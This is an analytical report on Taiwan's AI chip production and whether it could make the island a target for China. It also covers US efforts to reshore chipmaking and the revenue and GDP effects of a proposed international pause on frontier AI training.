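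When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China banned imports of Taiwanese citrus fruit and some fish and stopped exporting natural sand to the island, but did not restrict trade in chips. This is limited evidence that Beijing avoids hurting its own manufacturers when it can punish Taiwan in ways that harm them less, though it might not show the same restraint if it thought it was about to lose Taiwan.

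Bloomberg Economics' index of tension in the strait tracks Chinese military activity and official rhetoric. It peaked around Pelosi's visit and has run markedly higher since Lai took office in May 2024 than in the two years before. Over the same period, the AI boom made the world more dependent on Taiwan. Political events seem to explain the index better than dependence on chips does, at least for pressure short of war.

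## Could AI chips make Taiwan a target?

Taiwan's AI chips could give China a reason to attack, because an attack would cut off the hardware that American AI companies depend on. American export controls have strengthened this motive by leaving China with less to lose. For now the motive is probably weak. Losing the chips would slow American AI, but China would still need years to catch up in computing power, and there is little public sign that its leaders see Taiwan this way.

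### The case for attacking the chip supply

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, gave a full version of the argument. It has four steps:

1. American export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best AI chips, so China has less to lose if production stops.
2. The United States has a narrow lead in AI, which it owes largely to those same chips.
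3. American officials and technology executives describe advanced AI as a source of decisive economic and military power, and Chinese leaders may come to believe them.
4. If Beijing then decided that it was falling irrevocably behind, it could attack Taiwan to slow American progress and achieve unification at the same time.

On this account, Beijing also has a reason to attack soon, because an attack on Taiwan would do less damage to American AI as American plants make and package more of the chips. TSMC began making 4 nm chips in Arizona in 2025 but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected no meaningful American independence from the island before 2030.

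They add that several political dates fall close together. Xi has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. However, American intelligence agencies judge that Chinese leaders have no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

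The technology analyst Ben Thompson had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He thinks China has held off attacking Taiwan partly because its military and industrial advantages grow every year, so it makes sense to wait. But waiting would become dangerous for China if it were cut off from the chips while the United States was about to build AI of real military value.

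Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics will remain the primary factor in any decision by Beijing to go to war, and that a fragile economy and doubts about the readiness of his forces give Xi reasons for caution. They argue that AI adds a further incentive. It belongs in the term S of the earlier inequality, which is China's gain from denying chips to its rivals.

### China's shrinking stake in Taiwan's AI chips

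The first step of the argument is better supported in 2026 than when Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote it. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia, whose processors TSMC makes, had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024 and was on course for 8% in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, 2026). TrendForce expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90% of sales in 2026, up from 45% a year earlier. In December 2025 it had predicted about 50%.

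Sales figures overstate China's independence. A chip designed by a Chinese company may still be made in a foreign fab, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that the American company Nvidia remained dominant for training the most capable models.

Washington started this separation, but Beijing now wants it too. The Trump administration announced in late 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China. By then Chinese officials were pushing companies towards domestic chips, and the H200 shipments that followed brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, conceded that Chinese processors are less powerful but said their supply is guaranteed. Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion on data centres over five years and get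 at least 80% of the technology from domestic suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

*China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (Tanna, 2026), citing a Financial Times story, reports that Chinese regulators have consulted companies about stopping TSMC and other foreign firms from making advanced Chinese-designed chips. Taiwan is also tightening restrictions. It put Huawei and SMIC on its export control list in June 2025, and a year later it was considering limits on sales of powerful AI chips to all Chinese customers.

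Thompson would reverse the separation by letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best processors and letting Huawei use TSMC. He would also tighten the ban on chipmaking equipment so that China could not easily build its own alternative. China would then lose more from a war. The drawback is that China would progress faster in AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

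The H200 episode suggests that the remedy would be hard to carry out even if Washington wanted it. As Copeland's theory predicts, China has little reason to depend on a supply that a future president could cut off.

But export controls have not removed China's wider stake in Taiwan. Clients in mainland China still provided 7% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). TSMC counts revenue by where a customer is headquartered, so the 7% excludes the Apple processors that go into iPhones assembled in China. Chinese factories also need Taiwanese chips for ordinary goods, and most of the loss that Bloomberg Economics projects for China in a blockade has little to do with AI.

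### Who would lose more computing power?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, claims that if China invaded Taiwan, Western work on AI would suffer far more than China's own. The paper points out that China spends as much on chip manufacturing each year as the entire $52 billion in subsidies that the US set aside in the 2022 CHIPS Act. It adds that an invasion could give China a decisive advantage in AI.

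They are right that the United States would lose more in the supply of new chips. TSMC makes the main AI processors of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. It also makes OpenAI's first in-house chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. American plants could not fill the gap soon. Even by 2030, they would make only about 10% of the world's chips, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

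China could keep making its own processors. Huawei hopes to produce about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). SMIC makes them on a 7 nm-class process and gets far fewer usable chips per wafer than TSMC does from comparable processes. Huawei admits it can't meet demand even within China.

But chips already in data centres would keep running, and the United States has most of them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen over time, according to the institute's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

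Epoch's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022, as a unit of computing power. The world total is about 20 million.

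A rough calculation shows how long China might need to catch up if American companies could buy no new chips at all. On these figures the five American companies hold about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, which is 11.4 million more than China has. If each Ascend 950PR is worth half an H100 (an assumption), Huawei's target comes to about 0.4 million a year. At that constant rate China would need more than 28 years. If output instead doubled every year, total production in millions would be

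0.4 + 0.8 + 1.6 + 3.2 + 6.4 = 12.4

and China would draw level in the fifth year. Doubling is slightly slower than SMIC's own goal, a fivefold rise in its most advanced capacity over two years.

Other Chinese chipmakers and better designs would shorten the wait. American purchases since the end of 2025 would lengthen it, as would China's losses in a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the United States might keep much of its lead because it would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. That argument is somewhat weaker now that China imports fewer chips, but a war would also end Chinese companies' access to rented computers abroad, which make up a large part of ChinaTalk's estimate.

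Chinese production would suffer too. SMIC's 7 nm process relies almost completely on Western equipment, as Stratechery notes, so a wartime embargo on parts and servicing would make the doubling above optimistic. American forces might also bomb Chinese fabs, especially if China had bombed Taiwan's.

China would therefore gain on the United States compared with a future without a war, because American computing power would stop growing while China's grew slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that China could gain a decisive advantage, but this would happen only if China's chip output grew very fast for several years while the United States and its allies failed to rebuild theirs. It could happen sooner if Chinese developers learned to do much more with each chip.

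### Seizing the fabs and denying their output

China probably could not run TSMC's fabs after an invasion, even if they survived the fighting. Collins and Erickson (2023) explain in *Silicon Hegemon* that TSMC depends on many foreign suppliers. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and these machines need constant maintenance and spare parts. A few mostly Japanese companies supply the specialty chemicals, and TSMC's customers design their chips with American or British software. The Dutch, Japanese, American and British governments could stop these supplies within days. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines remotely.

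The staff would be another obstacle. Much of TSMC's advantage lies in what its engineers know, and some of them would flee or refuse to work for a Chinese owner, while others might stay and do the job badly. Collins and Erickson think that even a little "quiet quitting" could devastate output, because the process tolerates few errors.

China might avoid these problems if it took control without a war. Collins and Erickson imagine Chinese live-fire exercises scaring off commercial shipping for months, after which China offers to protect the island's traffic if TSMC sells a 51% stake. The fabs would be undamaged, and foreign suppliers might keep serving them because their home economies needed the chips. Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely but dangerous. The LessWrong post describes a related scenario in which China uses a blockade to bargain for looser export controls or access to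 TSMC's technology.

Denying the chips to the United States is much easier than running captured fabs, because the fabs only have to stop. Thompson points out that Chinese missiles could destroy them without an invasion, and a blockade could halt exports. The difficulty of running a captured fab therefore would not protect Taiwan against an attack meant to deny the chips, and neither would the threat in "Broken Nest" to destroy TSMC's plants.

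The Council on Foreign Relations article by Sherry Hsiao argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. It cites the proposal to keep Chinese companies away from TSMC, which would make no sense if Beijing wanted the island for its fabs. This is a good argument against the idea that China would attack to seize the fabs, but it doesn't rule out an attack to deny them to others, because China would lose less from a halt in TSMC's production if it no longer used TSMC.

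Missile strikes on the fabs would risk war with the United States and turn the people of Taiwan further against unification, without putting the island under Chinese rule, so the harm to American AI would have to justify the attack by itself. That harm is more likely to influence Beijing as a side benefit of an invasion or blockade it was already considering.

### How Beijing sees advanced AI

The motive to deny chips also depends on whether Chinese leaders expect AI to give one country a decisive lead. In 2025 there was little evidence that they did. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote that outsiders could not tell whether Xi thought the world was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They added that China seemed more interested in applying AI to fields such as robotics. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI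 connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* listed state-run Chinese media among those increasingly predicting AGI by 2029, but media coverage is weak evidence of what the leadership believes.

Chinese officials have since begun to treat the most capable AI models as a security issue. In the summer of 2026, some feared that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos model to find software weaknesses and target Chinese interests, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected American organisations. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called for a Chinese equivalent.

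In October China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would restrict core technology for some models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and for models that rank among the world's best. A ministry spokesperson spoke of misuse against critical infrastructure and defence industries, and of keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

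These measures show that Beijing regards advanced AI as valuable and dangerous, but not that it expects to lose a race. A government that restricts exports of its own models presumably thinks they are worth protecting. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones in 2026, and most estimates of the American lead are in months. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* noted that the draft controls came while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents.

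Chinese commentary on Taiwan's chips has focused instead on the complaint that the United States is draining Taiwan of its chipmaking. When Taipei considered tighter controls on AI chips in June 2026, the state newspaper Global Times quoted Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who accused Taiwan's government of currying favour with Washington and warned that the controls would hollow out the island's industry. Neither Li nor the newspaper's other commentators presented the fabs as the source of an American AI lead that China had to stop.

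Most of the writers who link AI to an attack on Taiwan are American. But one article isn't enough to establish what Chinese strategists think, and a government considering such an attack would have good reason not to discuss it.

### Would the gain be worth a war?

The AI part of S can be written as

p × r × D

where p is the chance, in Beijing's view, that the United States will gain a decisive AI lead, r is the share of that chance that an attack would remove, and D is the harm such a lead would do to China. Take D as 300 and r as 0.3, on the invented scale used earlier, where American intervention would cost China 100. If Beijing puts p at 5%, the gain is 4.5. If it puts p at 50%, the gain is 45. The motive could therefore grow tenfold through a change of belief alone, with no change in who buys Taiwan's chips, and an agreed pause might work in the other direction.

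The value of r depends on timing. If the decisive system is a few months away, American companies already own the chips to build it, and an attack would come too late. If it is fifteen years away, American companies would probably have time to replace Taiwan's production. An attack would slow American AI most if the system were perhaps one to five years away. The upper end of that range is very uncertain. The LessWrong post includes one estimate that other firms would catch up with TSMC in 20 months and another that chip production would be severely reduced for 15 years.

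China also has less risky ways to slow a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage AI projects that threaten them, starting with covert interference in training runs and escalating as far as strikes on data centres. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. China can also withhold rare earth metals and magnets, as it did in 2025. A government worried about American AI would have strong reasons to try sabotage or trade pressure before risking a war over Taiwan.

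In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, a partial parallel that Hendrycks and colleagues also mention. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Governments do consider preventive attacks on a rival's technology, but in that case the fear of a new superweapon was not enough to prompt one.

An attack on Taiwan would also set back China's own AI, because China would lose foreign equipment and rented computing power and its economy would suffer. Defense One suggests that China's leaders might accept a global depression if they emerged far stronger from it. That is possible, but on the estimates above, China would spend years catching up in computing power during a deep slump. The attack could also convince Washington that AI was worth a crash programme and make any later agreement on limits much harder to reach.

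A war might also begin for reasons unrelated to AI. The LessWrong post argues that AI forecasters too often assume a conflict over Taiwan would be about AI, when it could come before either government takes AGI seriously. China is building specialised landing barges, practising with civilian ferries and holding larger exercises around the island. When the post appeared, users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post's author thought the 2027 figure was a bit high, and it is hard to reconcile with the American intelligence assessment.

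Even if Beijing attacked Taiwan over a political dispute and AI played no part in the decision, its view of AI could still affect how it fought the war. It could spare TSMC's fabs to have something to bargain with, or hit them because American AI companies depend on them.

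## Is dependence on Taiwan already falling without a pause?

Even without a pause, American dependence on Taiwan's fabs is falling, but slowly. Current forecasts still have Taiwan making more advanced chips than any other country in the 2030s. China's dependence on Taiwan's advanced chips is falling faster, largely because Washington keeps restricting China's access to them.

### TSMC's plants in Arizona

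TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on plants in Arizona. It first committed $65 billion, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, according to NIST, the US government's standards agency. Arab48's *تي إس إم سي" تدخل معركة الرقائق* (2026) reports that the full plan has ten fabs and two packaging plants.

Only one of these fabs is making chips so far. It has produced 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, with yields similar to those in Taiwan, according to Plant Services' *TSMC to invest $100 billion to expand semiconductor manufacturing facilities in Arizona*. TSMC has finished building a second fab, for 3 nm chips, and expects volume production there in 2027. That would be more than four years after it began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan, at the end of 2022. A third fab, for 2 nm and newer processes, should open by the end of the decade.

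Arizona's share of TSMC's output is still small. TSMC said in 2022 that the first two fabs would make more than 600,000 wafers a year once both were running. That is about 3.5% of the company's total 2024 capacity of roughly 17 million wafers.

The share should be much larger for the newest chips. Plant Services reports that Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and newer once all the planned fabs are complete. But TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gave the same figure in April 2025, when the plan had six fabs instead of ten. Either the figure is out of date or TSMC now expects to build more in Taiwan as well.

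In 2025 TSMC was still sending AI chips made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a plant near Phoenix in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. Until Amkor or TSMC packages these chips at scale in the United States, a blockade of Taiwan would hold up even AI processors whose wafers were made in Arizona.

TSMC may also build in Texas. It is discussing a role in Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run the fab, while Musk has said that his own companies will. Morningstar analysts estimated that matching the project's full scale would triple TSMC's effective capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. They left the project out of their forecasts because the companies had not reached an agreement.

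### The N-2 rule

Taiwan limits which chipmaking processes its companies can take abroad. In 2025 the legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to let the government block large overseas investments on national security grounds. Officials first spoke of keeping foreign plants one generation behind those at home. By late 2025 they described a two-generation gap, known as the N-2 rule.

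Whether the rule allows TSMC to make 3 nm chips in Arizona in 2027 depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC began making 2 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and planned to introduce its A16 process in late 2026 and A14 in 2028. If A16 is a new generation, 3 nm production in Arizona will be two generations behind and within the rule. If A16 is only an improved version of 2 nm, Arizona will be one generation behind until A14 arrives, and TSMC would have to delay production there or get an exception.

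The rule probably changes little in practice, because TSMC has its own reasons to start new processes in Taiwan. Arab48 reported that the company's researchers need to work closely with the production lines. The rule also restricts only the type of process, not the number of chips.

It gives Taiwan's position in AI chips only limited protection, because a plant two generations behind can still make AI processors that are in heavy demand. Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a 4 nm-class process, and their successors, called Rubin, use 3 nm. TSMC's Arizona plant made its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025.

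### The 50-50 proposal and the trade deal

In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips Americans need. He argued that Washington could not protect Taiwan if it had to get its own chips from there. Taiwan's vice premier and lead negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her team had not discussed such a split and would not agree to one. But that December President Lai said he supported American efforts to increase chip production, and listed the help Taiwanese companies would need, according to the Taipei Times.

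The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment in January 2026. The United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would guarantee at least $250 billion of credit for further investment. According to Tom's Hardware, the promised investment included $100 billion that TSMC had already announced in March 2025.

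Taiwan's planned investment already exceeds the $250 billion target. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin told legislators in October 2026 that TSMC had announced about $200 billion since President Trump took office, and that other chip and server companies had said they intended to invest $55 billion (聯合新聞網, *美車零關稅還要過兩關 卓揆談台美ART*). Companies can still delay or cancel these plans, and the memorandum does not specify how much any particular company must invest (Chung and Ho 2026, *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12*).

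### What is the 40% goal?

Lutnick also set a goal of 40%, which sources describe in two ways. According to DW, his aim in January was for 40% of Taiwan's chipmaking, suppliers included, to move to American soil. He repeated it in September, saying Taiwan would bring "40% of their chip production to America", according to TaiwanPlus' *Lutnick*. The Stimson Center instead describes a plan for American plants to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

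DW's version matches what Lutnick said, but neither version appears in the US Department of Commerce's official summary of the deal, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. The 40% is therefore best treated as Lutnick's goal rather than a promise by Taiwan. The Stimson Center cites a Reuters report from February in which Taiwan called a 40% shift of its chip capacity "impossible".

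The deal's tariff rules fit the US-demand version better. Once a Taiwanese company has finished a new American plant, it can import 1.5 times that plant's capacity without paying any future chip tariff. If it makes 10 chips in the United States, it can import 15 more duty-free, and the American plant then supplies 10 of the 25, or 40%. The match may be a coincidence.

The two versions set targets that differ considerably in size. North American customers provided about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If that share reflects American demand, meeting 40% of that demand would take about 30% of TSMC's output (0.4 × 0.75). Arizona might eventually make that share of TSMC's chips at 2 nm and newer, but not of all TSMC's chips, and not by January 2029.

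### Ratification and tariffs at the end of 2026

The trade deal is still not in force in Taiwan. Negotiators signed a fuller Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026, but Taiwan's legislature must approve it. The opposition controls the legislature and promised a strict review (Wang 2026, *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal*). Chung and Ho reported that the opposition objected to, among other things, a clause requiring Taiwan to spend at least 3% of GDP on defence.

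The review stalled because the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the deal was meant to limit. After the ruling, a temporary 10% tariff replaced them, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). In July the Trump administration put a 10% duty on some Taiwanese goods under Section 301, a different law that covers unfair trade practices. It proposed a 15% rate in November. Taiwan's government will send both documents to the legislature once that rate is final. Cheng expects the final American report in January or February 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *等了一年…零關稅美製車何時上路*.

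Chips face separate tariffs under Section 232, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced processors not intended for use in the United States (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). Chips for American data centres are exempt (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). A government review of that exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August. A technology trade association estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year.

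The administration has also planned a wider chip tariff, with concessions for companies that build in the United States. Lutnick warned in January that Taiwanese companies that did not invest there could face rates of up to 100%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick Says Some Korean, Taiwanese Firms Risk 100% Chip Tariffs* (2026). The administration had not announced the wider tariff as of 26 November, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. So far the threat of tariffs has probably moved more production than the tariffs themselves, and TSMC's large plans to build in the United States should protect most of its chips if the wider tariff takes effect.

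### Other chipmakers

Intel and Samsung, TSMC's only established rivals in the most advanced logic chips, both have new American fabs. The US government owns about 10% of Intel, according to Fox Business' *Lutnick says Greenland is key to US national security*. Intel began volume production in Arizona in late 2025 on its 18A process, which competes with TSMC's 2 nm, but it has used 18A mainly for its own processors. In July 2025, it warned that it might stop developing the next process if it found no major outside customer. That same month, Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's chips in Taylor, Texas.

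Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, made its first 2 nm test transistors in July 2025. It aims for volume production in 2027 but has never made chips at scale.

These companies could not quickly take over TSMC's orders in a war, because a design made for TSMC's process needs extensive rework before another company can manufacture it. That rework can take a year or more. The companies would help most if customers had already designed some of their chips for two manufacturers.

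China's SMIC is behind all three in process technology. TechInsights found in December 2025 that a new Huawei phone processor used an improved SMIC process that was still less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Reuters reported that same month that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

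### American rules are cutting China's purchases

China is losing access to Taiwan's advanced chips before it can replace them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires foreign chipmakers to presume that logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below are restricted AI chips if they have enough transistors. Designers headquartered in China can no longer overcome that presumption without special approval, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). One industry source said the rule would also affect processors for smartphones and self-driving cars.

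Al Bayan's *واشنطن تشدد الخناق على الرقائق الصينية* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that TSMC has begun suspending some Chinese orders and that customers without an American licence would generally have to use older processes such as 28 and 40 nm. TSMC had not confirmed this.

If Washington enforces the rule strictly, it will weaken the self-harm mechanism more than earlier controls on AI chips did, because phones and cars are a larger part of the Chinese economy. In a war, China would still lose older Taiwanese chips and much of its foreign trade.

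American policy has been inconsistent, however. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of more than 879,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD to China, although it is unclear how many arrived. Nvidia later stopped shipping its H200 processor to China, so Beijing still can't count on future supply.

### Do plants abroad weaken the shield?

With chip plants in Arizona, the United States would lose less if Taiwan's fabs stopped, so it would have less reason to intervene. But the Stimson Center argues that closer cooperation between American and Taiwanese companies, backed by enormous investments in AI, could tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's.

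TSMC's investment in Arizona gives Washington only a weak reason to protect Taiwan, because a fab in Phoenix would survive even if China took the island. The Arizona fabs' dependence on TSMC's research and engineers in Taiwan is a stronger reason, and it will last for as long as TSMC develops its technology there. Without that support, the fabs could keep running for a time on the processes they already had, but they might never get the next one.

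There was little sign in 2026 that TSMC's investment in America led the US to protect Taiwan more. TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans in July, but Trump had still not approved the $14 billion arms package by the start of December. He might have treated Taiwan worse without the investment, but we can't observe that.

Lutnick's argument for the 50-50 split also has some merit. If China blockaded Taiwan today, an American president would face a chip shortage within weeks and strong pressure to accept Beijing's terms. A president with a large supply at home could hold out for longer. American plants therefore make it easier for the United States to stand by Taiwan as well as to abandon it.

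Plants abroad also reduce what China would gain by cutting its rivals off from chips (S in the earlier inequality), while barely changing China's own economic loss (C). Suppose again that intervention would mean a loss of 100 for China, and that the plants lower S by 6. If they also lower the chance of intervention from 50% to 46%, China's expected loss from intervention falls by 4, so an attack becomes less attractive by 2. But if the chance falls to 40%, the expected loss falls by 10 and an attack becomes more attractive by 4.

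These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The effect in either direction is probably small this decade because Arizona will make only a small part of the chips American companies need. In the longer term, the effect depends on whether Washington's interest in Taiwan rests mainly on chips or on the older strategic reasons for defending the island.

### When could the United States do without Taiwan's fabs?

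Forecasts put this well beyond 2030. Varadarajan and colleagues expected American plants to have 28% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm by 2032, up from almost none in 2022, and Taiwan's share to fall from 69% to 47%. In January 2026 Taiwan's economics minister, Kung, gave a forecast for chips at 5 nm and newer that covers only capacity in Taiwan and the United States.

| Forecast | What it covers | Year | United States | Taiwan |
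|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues, 2024 | World logic capacity below 10 nm | 2032 | 28% | 47% |
| Kung, 2026 | Capacity at 5 nm and newer, the two countries only | 2030 | 15% | 85% |
| Kung, 2026 | Capacity at 5 nm and newer, the two countries only | 2036 | 20% | 80% |

If we leave other countries out of the 2032 forecast as well, the American share is 37%, about twice Kung's figure. Varadarajan and colleagues published before TSMC raised its Arizona plan above $65 billion, so their forecast could now be too low. But the forecast depends on companies building what they have announced, and Intel has since delayed its large Ohio project. Kung's government has an interest in reassuring voters that the industry will stay. The American share in the early 2030s probably lies between the two forecasts.

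Even 28% of world capacity would not make the United States independent. If American companies needed 70% of the world's advanced logic chips, slightly less than their share of TSMC's revenue, plants in the United States would cover 40% of their needs (28 ÷ 70). South Korea and Japan could supply some of the rest, but their own companies would be short of chips too.

Dependence on Taiwan can also grow while Taiwan's share of supply falls. Suppose American companies use 100 units of advanced chips today, all from Taiwan, and 300 units in 2032, with 40% from elsewhere. They would then need 180 units from Taiwan, and losing those could do more damage than losing 100 would now.

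These forecasts assume demand for chips stays strong. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the pace of construction in Arizona would depend on demand, according to Arab48. A sharp fall in orders for AI chips could therefore delay the American plants and leave the United States relying on Taiwan for longer.

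## How much chip demand would a pause remove?

In its first year, a frontier AI pause might cost TSMC from 3% to 40% of the revenue it would otherwise earn. The loss depends on what the agreement restricts and on the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from AI chips, which the company gave only roughly for 2025. A halt to AI chip production would cost the most. A cap on training alone could cost nearly as much if companies moved their training chips to inference and stopped buying new ones.

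### AI's share of TSMC's revenue

High-performance computing accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones for 21%, according to Market Business News. The 68% overstates AI's share because the category also includes processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. TSMC separately counts AI accelerators, which it has defined as the graphics processors, custom AI chips and memory controllers that data centres use to train and run AI models. These accounted for a "high-teens" percentage of revenue in 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), while high-performance computing as a whole accounted for 58%.

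The AI share has almost certainly risen since. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, declined to give a new figure for the growth of AI accelerators and said only that it was "stronger and stronger and stronger".

AI chips bring in roughly 20% to 40% of TSMC's revenue, based on published figures. In an average quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing was $17.7 billion, including about $5.5 billion from AI accelerators (taking "high-teens" as 18% of total revenue). In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing revenue was $31.8 billion. If accelerators kept the same share of that category, they brought in about $9.9 billion, or 21% of TSMC's revenue. If they accounted for all of the category's growth since 2025, they brought in $19.6 billion, or 42%.

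The higher figure also partly accounts for the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI data centres need. Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)* notes that TSMC excludes these from its growth target for AI chips, although AI increases demand for them too.

TSMC expects its revenue to grow by 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That would bring revenue to about $176 billion, of which roughly $35 billion to $70 billion would come from AI chips.

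### AI in Taiwan's economy

Taiwan's GDP was almost 13% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and exports of AI hardware drove much of that growth. But export figures overstate how much Taiwan earns from AI, because they include the cost of imported parts, which GDP excludes. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble AI servers from expensive parts, many of them imported, and keep only a small part of the sale price.

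TSMC adds a much larger share of the value of what it sells. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter. Those costs include wages and the wear on machinery, which also count towards GDP. Assuming that three-quarters of TSMC's AI revenue is value added in Taiwan and that Taiwan's GDP is about $950 billion, the company's AI chips contribute roughly 3% to 6% of GDP.

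A pause that ended those sales would therefore take about 3% to 6% off Taiwan's GDP directly. Server assemblers, TSMC's suppliers and the shops where its engineers spend their wages would lose income too. Taiwan's economy shrank by less than 2% in both the 2001 and 2009 recessions, so this would be a severe shock if nothing offset it. The direct loss would still be at most half of the 12.5% of GDP that Bloomberg Economics expects Taiwan to lose in a year-long blockade.

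TSMC would also build less. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, but it imports much of its equipment, so cutting that budget would reduce Taiwan's GDP by much less than the amount cut.

### What the MIRI draft would restrict

How much of this revenue a pause would remove depends on its rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose detailed rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

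The draft limits the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would be present at the data centre.

These limits are low enough that the draft would have banned DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's threshold below the computation used to train recent models, because better methods let developers get more from the same computation each year.

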